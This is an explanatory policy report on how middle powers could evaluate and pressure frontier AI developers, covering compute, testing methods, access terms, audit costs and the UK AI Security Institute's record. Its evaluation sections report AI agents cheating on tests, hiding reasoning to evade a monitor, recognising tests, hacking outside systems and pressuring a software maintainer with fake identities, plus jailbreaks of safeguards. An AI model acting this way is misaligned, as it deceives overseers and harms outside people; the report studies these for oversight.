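# How Middle Powers Could Vet and Pressure Frontier AI Developers: The UK, EU, Japan, Australia and South Korea

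## Which countries are middle powers in AI, and why would they check models built abroad?

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI models. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries control most of the infrastructure behind it. Most governments are therefore responsible for the safety of people who use these models daily, but have little authority over the companies that train them and often no independent knowledge of what the models can do.

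In AI policy, a middle power is a state or bloc that has no frontier developer but matters as a market, regulator, supplier or host of infrastructure. The UK, the European Union, Japan, Australia and South Korea all fit this definition. Testing capacity, domestic computing power or a frontier lab of their own might let them audit foreign models and win stronger safety commitments from the models' developers.

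A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Because what counts as "most capable" keeps changing, lawmakers often use the amount of compute that went into a model as a proxy. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. The compute that went into a model is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in its training. When a developer does not publish that total, researchers estimate it from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes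 that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an outside check of a developer's models, practices and safety claims, including evaluations. If a developer says its model will not help anyone design a pathogen, an evaluator tries to get the model to help. An auditor also asks whether the tested safeguards are the ones customers get, who inside the company signed off, and what happened to earlier warnings.

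### Where the line falls

Two definitions of a middle power in AI are in current use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, bases its definition on wealth and includes "most advanced economies that are not the US or China".

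The two tests give the same answer for the five jurisdictions here but differ on some lower-income countries. Schwab and colleagues object that a wealth test excludes Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft rules would place some of the heaviest duties in the study's sample on model providers. But the definitions serve different purposes. Leicht wants to identify countries that have something to trade with Washington or Beijing, and a strong industrial economy matters more for that than strict legislation.

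France and Canada are borderline cases. Each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues count both countries as middle powers because outside estimates put both companies' training compute below 10²⁶ FLOP, though one large training run could move either country out of the group.

The UK is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Schwab and colleagues count the UK as a middle power, although their test depends on where a developer has its headquarters. This is consistent only if DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) record a firm's headquarters separately from where it operates, and they warn that neither connection alone establishes government control. British law applies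 to DeepMind's offices and staff, but Alphabet is in California, under US law, and can move work elsewhere. It seems right to treat the UK as a middle power, though an unusual one because it hosts a major American-owned developer.

### How uneven the distribution of compute is

The imbalance is clearest in chips. Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a proposal for a joint lab, gives October 2025 totals of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK). The G7 figure leaves out South Korea, Australia and most EU members.

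A rough calculation converts those stocks into training time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and a well-run cluster might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, the six countries' 79,000 chips would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if they all worked on one job, while the American stock would need under three days.

The absolute numbers are much too low, however. Abecassis and colleagues drew on the research group Epoch AI's database of chip clusters, which in May 2025 showed the United States with about three-quarters of world cluster performance and China with 15 percent. The database covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's clusters by performance, according to *US vs China*, an online compilation of statistics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents,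 so the three figures above add up to about 8 percent of the total.

The gaps are probably uneven, too. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. The true figures may be much higher. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total near two million, more than eight times the figure in the Blueprint.

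In October 2026 Epoch AI published a count based instead on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so these records reveal much about where the chips go. By this count, 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead is growing, with the US share of new compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China held about 18 percent of chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. It also had only three of the sixty or so biggest AI data centres in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

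Subtracting the American and Chinese shares in the newer count leaves about 18 percent of the world's AI compute for all other countries. That is more than the Blueprint's figures suggest, but the five jurisdictions share it with the Gulf states, India, Southeast Asia and others. They also control less compute than they host. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, several times what all countries outside the United States and China host. A data centre near London or Tokyo may well belong to one of these companies.

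### Why a government would want its own view

One reason for middle powers to check AI models built abroad is that a model acquires any dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. A regulator in Seoul who inspects a hospital's chatbot cannot tell from the chatbot alone whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power grid or make a chemical weapon. A person who misuses the model can also be in any country. Schwab and colleagues start their mapping from the observation that a small number of developers make the decisions, while the risks are global.

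The companies also run most of the tests on their own models, know the most about the failures, and largely choose which failures to disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than most rules, but even it leaves the provider to judge whether a near miss is serious enough to matter.

Self-reporting by AI developers has some value. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The two developers published their accounts despite having a commercial reason to keep quiet. But an outsider cannot tell from a voluntary disclosure what the company left out, and a second set of tests is one of the few ways to find out.

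The developer's home government may have tested the same model but may not share what it learned. The evidence for this worry is indirect, since it concerns access to models and doesn't show Washington withholding test results that an ally needed. Leicht points to American policy writing that questions sharing advanced AI even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states with frontier developers could hold back their best systems from states that depend on them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how a US export-control order briefly cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models in June 2026. A list of a model's dangerous abilities would also be useful to an attacker, so a government that hesitates to share a model has similar reasons to hesitate to share the list.

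Sceptics doubt that any of this justifies policing developers. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht's later writing as holding that middle-power regulation was always marginal to frontier development, that using it as a constraint now does more harm than good, and that these states should concentrate on how AI is deployed at home. This is a serious argument, but a country with no hope of changing a model would still have reason to test it. For example, a financial supervisor deciding whether banks may hand their payment systems to an AI agent needs to know how that agent behaves under attack, and the developer's marketing material is a poor source.

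### From testing to influence

Whether findings can change the model itself is the more ambitious question. For that to happen, five things have to hold in sequence:

1. The government has the capacity to test: skilled people, sound methods, secure facilities and enough compute.
2. It gets access to the models that matter, preferably before release.
3. The tests produce findings that are correct and that the developer did not already have, or had not acted on.
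4. The government has leverage, meaning the ability to impose a cost or withhold a benefit that a developer or its home government cares about.
5. The developer does something differently as a result, such as strengthening a safeguard or delaying a release.

Vetting and pressuring a developer requires access to its models, skill in testing them, and leverage over the company. Skilled testers without access can study only open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Access without skill may be worse than nothing, since a weak test that finds no danger can falsely reassure people. A government with leverage but no findings can make demands, but it won't know which ones would make a model safer.

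The fourth step currently looks weakest. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have provisions in at least three of the four areas they studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Countries may still have leverage without formal powers. A developer may fix a flaw because a tester it respects has pointed it out, or because it wants government contracts, and a count of legal provisions would not capture either influence.

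Middle powers have three main routes into this sequence. They can build testing capacity, usually in a national institute, which supplies the first step directly and may help with the second if developers come to value the testers' work. They can build domestic compute, which allows larger tests and keeps essential services running at home. Or they can build a frontier lab, alone or jointly, which would give them first-hand knowledge of how these models are made and an alternative supplier. Support falls as the options become more expensive. Leicht would build only enough compute to run crucial systems at home and would seek bargaining power in industries that AI depends on. Abecassis and colleagues think that anything short of a shared lab leaves these countries either dependent or weak.

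The five have different strengths. The UK has DeepMind's London headquarters and AISI, an early model for the government institutes that other countries later set up. The EU has a continent-sized market and makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals from Astralis Foundation, describes the EU's rules for frontier AI companies as the first binding ones. Japan supplies materials and production equipment to the chip industry, and its manufacturers hold decades of factory data that would be hard to collect anywhere else. South Korea is a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity. It produced eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to its science ministry, as cited by Brookings. Australia has less influence over the chip supply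 chain than the other four, but it belongs to the Five Eyes, and its online-safety rules already cover AI-generated material.

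## What does a government need in order to test a frontier model properly?

An evaluation starts with a worry about what a model might do and ends with a judgement about how serious the risk is. For example, AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has built harder tests as the models improved.

### From a threat to a judgement

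The tester first chooses a threat and specifies the attacker, the target and the harm. For example, the tester might ask whether the model could let someone with modest skills break into a company's network without an expert's help. Asking only whether the model could help hackers is too vague to test. The tester can then divide the threat into tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing code that exploits it.

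AISI has 95 narrow tasks of this kind in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task the tester hides a string of characters, known as a flag, inside a simulated system, and the model passes if it finds the string. AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a long series of steps by itself. The ranges test whether a model can carry out a full attack, which it may fail to do even if it does well on single tasks.

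Testing also requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one, or once it can run its own code and read the error messages. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on an agent's compute changes its measured ability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and testers can't detect the mistake from the score. A government therefore has to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a determined attacker would.

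A score means little until the tester compares it with something. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular reported that the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Such comparisons show whether models are improving, but testers also need a comparison with people to learn how much a model would help an attacker. For misuse, the most direct method is to give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and see how much further the first group gets.

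METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, builds the human comparison into its main measure, the "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR counted the model's cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

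METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI ability. That is a sensible way to reach a judgement from bad data, but the outside test then depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

Cheating is common enough that testers have to plan for it. The Decoder reported that AISI found it in all five frontier models it checked on cyber tasks, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. An automatic scorer may count a cheat as a pass, so someone has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

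### What each level of access reveals

The public version of a model is the weakest basis for a test. It shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but its safeguards hide what it could do without them. Query limits may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics, and the model is already available to the public by the time they find any danger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes these points in a survey of the access that developers grant.

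A developer can go further and provide a copy of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol like this. If such a model fails a task, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability, though its answers alone still don't show why it failed. The tester can also compare it with the public version to see how much of the public version's safety depends on safeguards that an attacker might get round.

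Testers want the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, because it can show whether the model lacked the knowledge, decided not to help or looked for a way to cheat. Developers often show customers only a summary of it. Even the full reasoning is an incomplete record, and it may be getting worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Telling it that a monitor would read the reasoning could lead it to write much less, which sometimes let it evade that monitor.

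A tester who is allowed to train the model further can look for abilities that prompting does not bring out. The tester trains the model on examples of the dangerous task and sees how quickly it improves. At this level of access, a developer may also share the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which helps the tester study rare behaviour. A thousand sampled answers will almost certainly miss a harmful one that comes up once in 100,000 tries, but with the probabilities a tester can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. Developers have reason to hesitate, because an outsider can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

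With access to the weights, a tester can read the model's internal activity while it works, change that activity and see what happens. This offers the best chance of catching sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed frontier model. Access to the weights does not show how the company behaves, such as whether managers ignored a warning or whether a more capable model is already running inside the company.

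Testers can settle such questions only with access to documents and staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave testers access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific (2026), a blog that carried their report. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Testing a single model would not have uncovered this. Even so, the investigators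 could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The terms of access matter as much as its depth. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A government that accepts similar terms may be unable to tell the public about alarming findings.

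Time is often the scarcest part of access. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. In a few days a team can run its existing tests, but it can't design new ones for abilities it did not expect or rerun the ones that broke. The drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work on an old version.

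### Testing without taking the weights

A developer can offer most of this without letting the weights leave its servers. The simplest arrangement is a special interface through which the tester sends questions, requests further training or reads selected internal signals. For documents, Charnock and colleagues point to methods that other industries use, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, and logs of every file an auditor opens. They consider letting testers train the model further "clearly within reach" for developers today, though they accept that a tester's notes on defeating a safeguard would be valuable to an attacker.

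Testers also have secrets to protect. If a developer can see the test questions, it can train its next model on them, and a government's questions about weapons may draw on classified knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) therefore calls for test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the test.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. The developer loads the encrypted model, the tester loads the encrypted questions, and the chip releases only the results both agreed to share. Anthropic and AISI have tried this on H100 chips with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small systems outside commercial use. For the largest models, a government must still either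 trust the developer's interface or send its people to the developer's offices.

### How many trials, and at what price?

The computing bill for a set of tests is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure and charge for text. Suppose a tester gives a model AISI's 95 narrow tasks ten times each, and every attempt uses five million tokens. Prices vary by model, and text that a model writes usually costs more than text it reads, so take $10 per million tokens as an illustrative average:

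95 tasks × 10 attempts × 5 million tokens × $10 per million tokens = $47,500

Each attempt costs $50. If the tester allows 50 million tokens per attempt to elicit more ability, testing one model for one type of threat costs $475,000. Good elicitation can therefore cost far more than the basic test. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that saves money by ending the runs once an estimate is precise enough.

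Tokens are only part of the cost of an audit, because auditors also examine safeguards, review documents and conduct interviews. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and give rough estimates of what each would cost.

| Level of assurance | Typical length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
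| 2. Moderate | Several months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

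In January 2026 they considered the first level the best of current practice, the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. These sums are small for any of the five jurisdictions. By these estimates, a government that wanted moderate assurance about five developers would pay more than $5 million, if the developers gave its auditors access.

The number of trials also limits what a test with no failures can prove. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent.

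The GPT-6 Astra system card contains two clean results of this kind. In one of Apollo's experiments, the model produced no false data labels in 20,000 control runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged none at the highest level of severity. The true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a model that handled ten million such tasks a day would fail this badly about 550 times a day.

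These limits assume that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only half, the possible rate doubles. Trials that are variations on one task also provide little evidence about other tasks, and small samples can miss a real problem. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated cyber challenge that prohibited internet access, and the model went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, 100 runs would have had about a two-in-three chance of showing no violations.

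To show that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need three million trials without a failure, which would cost $150 million at $50 each. Repeated testing alone cannot give enough assurance about catastrophic failures. The developer also has to explain why such a failure should not happen, and auditors have to check that explanation.

### When a model recognises the test

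All of this becomes less reliable if a model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave well only during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two AISI co-authors, measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. It gave them 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones.

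The study probably overstates how often models notice a test, since a model that can recognize one when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted. The ratings also depend partly on which model wrote the session. In one experiment, this accounted for 11 percent of the variation, and every model rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

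Models also often recognise that they are being tested without being prompted. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41 percent of samples at one setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At a higher setting, Astra's rate was 51 percent. Because of these rates and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

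It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gathers experiments with mixed results. In one, researchers strengthened or weakened models' awareness of tests, and safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, they added or removed remarks about testing in the written reasoning of open-weight models, and the answers changed little or not at all. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks is somewhat reassuring. GPT-6 Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced awareness of a test. That comparison can't rule out awareness that the models never put into words.

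*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that testers should narrow their safety claims when they know that a model behaves differently under test. For example, a report could state that a model stayed within its limits in a simulation but often suspected that it was in one, and leave open what it would do elsewhere. Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish each test's results with a measure of how easily a model can recognise that it is being tested. Both suggestions seem right, but they don't solve the problem. Making tests more realistic helps, but it also creates new dangers.

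### Keeping a test contained

AISI discovered those dangers in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions, which occurred in ten of the 122 runs of a single cyber challenge that AISI had set for seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

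The agents already had internet access, which AISI had given them so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the agents' full ability. Both were common practice. But errors in some instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve by the intended route, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The team was relying on general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself.

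AISI now requires a justification for giving an agent internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Cutting off internet access is insufficient because isolation can fail. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests that Irregular had meant to keep offline. Agents can also learn about a testing facility from inside a closed environment. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in one, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

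Simulation is safer but gives weaker evidence. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI built a test in which other AI models simulated the whole outside world. When the rules did not mention internet access, the model went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, and its actions included attacks on simulated open-source projects. It also often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behavior. A new institute in Canberra or Seoul would face the same choice between realism and safety, with less experience. A developer would have good reason to inspect the institute's containment before handing over a model with the safeguards off.

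### The team, and what it can learn from open weights

Skilled people are likely to be harder to obtain than equipment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and notes that it recruits them on lower pay than the private sector offers. A competent team needs engineers who can build agents and elicit their full ability, statisticians, and specialists in each threat, because a programmer can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. After July 2026 it also needs security staff who watch the tests live. Some of the tools are free, such as AISI's Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations that several other national institutes already use.

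Some of the staff need security clearance, because a tester may need classified knowledge to tell whether an answer about a weapon is actually dangerous. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. Brundage and colleagues expect the highest level of audit to involve governments, and suggest it may need cleared auditors from more than one country. Middle powers might have a role there, since American and Chinese auditors would each have trouble convincing the other side.

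The team needs far less compute than a large national cluster provides. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the team needs ordinary machines for the simulated networks and a budget for tokens. To run an open-weight model itself, it needs enough chip memory to hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each would hold one copy. Running many tests at once or training the model further takes several times as much.

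Open-weight models let a government start testing without anyone's permission. Its staff can remove a model's refusals, train it further and study its internal activity, all of which the developer of a closed model might forbid. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models' ability to recognise tests. AISI used open protein models to study whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data works as a safeguard, and found it effective but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further.

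Open models also give a delayed view of the frontier. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that tests only open models will therefore learn of a dangerous cyber ability months after a few companies and their customers have it, when anyone can download a model with that ability and nobody can recall it. Testing open models is still useful for preparing hospitals and power companies, but it provides no information about the safeguards on closed models or about unreleased models that developers use internally.

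## What has the UK's AI Security Institute achieved without legal powers?

AISI tests unreleased models because their developers agree to it. No British law requires a company to share a model or to act on what AISI finds. Its record since 2023 is therefore the best evidence of how much a middle power can achieve through expertise and goodwill.

### From taskforce to institute

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. In September it announced Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer for AI research. In November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out that the institute would test advanced models,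 do its own research and share what it learned with policymakers and other governments, but would not be a regulator.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change of name to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's existing focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement adds that the work does not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The change also kept AISI to subjects where a government has secrets and specialists that a company lacks, which gives developers a reason to cooperate.

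AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to the national research programme's computing facilities, which are worth over £1.5 billion and shared with other researchers. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), allocates AISI £240 million from a research budget that covers the four years to March 2030. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than £66 million even before inflation. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but neither is evidence that the budget will grow as models and tests become more expensive.

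AISI recruits from AI companies and universities as well as the civil service. Its leaders have included a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To compete for such people, the government adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 in total, depending on seniority, which is far below what a frontier developer pays its senior researchers. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary, recommends that Canada copy the scheme. It argues that public pay needs only to narrow the gap with the companies, because some people will accept less to do public service.

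The institute is also close to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became vice-chair in September 2026 and took a second post as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Developers know that a tester with such access can get a warning to the top of government in a day.

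### What the developers promised

At Bletchley, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not specify how long testers would have, what access they would get or what would happen if they found something alarming. The Commons science committee later described it in stronger terms, as an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, Wired-Gov reported in 2024.

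Sixteen companies, including South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, made more detailed promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks would be intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. But the companies set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. They are meant to consider results from outside evaluators and their "home governments", but the UK is not the home government of most signatories. AISI's access therefore rests on the Bletchley understanding and on separate agreements that DSIT says AISI has since reached with the major frontier developers.

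In return, AISI's specialists test developers' safeguards by attacking them, free of charge. Companies can also tell customers and regulators that a government has tested their models. Some developers get a research partner too, as Google DeepMind did under its memorandum of understanding with AISI. Developers may also have cooperated in the hope of avoiding regulation, although that motive is hard to prove.

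The arrangement began to fail within months. *Computer Weekly* reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports in *Politico* that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. In August 2025 *TIME* reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it to the public that March. About sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise.

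Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. They reportedly withheld the models from AISI before launch because the White House had asked them to wait for American tests. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AISI had no legal remedy in this case or in Google's in 2025, although Google appears to have made its own choice while Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to their government.

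### What the tests found, and what changed

AISI published its first major results in May 2024. It had tested five models already on the market, and all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The report identified the models only by colour, so outsiders could not tell which companies needed to act or check whether any did.

The first published pre-deployment tests came later that year. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, comparing each with earlier models on biology, hacking and software development. The upgraded Claude passed 36 percent of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier model tested. The institutes published both reports after the models were on sale. The reports described what the models could do and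 did not attribute any changes in either model to the tests.

There is much better evidence that AISI's work has led developers to change their safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had been trying to break its protections against biological misuse since May, while ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were still in development. OpenAI had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy documents and versions of the models that did not refuse requests. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI said it responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers.

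Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. It disguised the text so that Anthropic's filters missed it. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack, because patching that one method would have left similar ones open.

Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, so their accounts need some caution. But they were also admitting that their safeguards had failed, and the British government gives the same general picture. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens. Neither figure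 shows how serious the flaws were, how many the developers left unfixed, or how many they would have found without AISI's help.

AISI summarised two years of testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The report covers more than 30 models and combines their results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, and that the length of some cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. It also reports that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from below 5 percent two years earlier.

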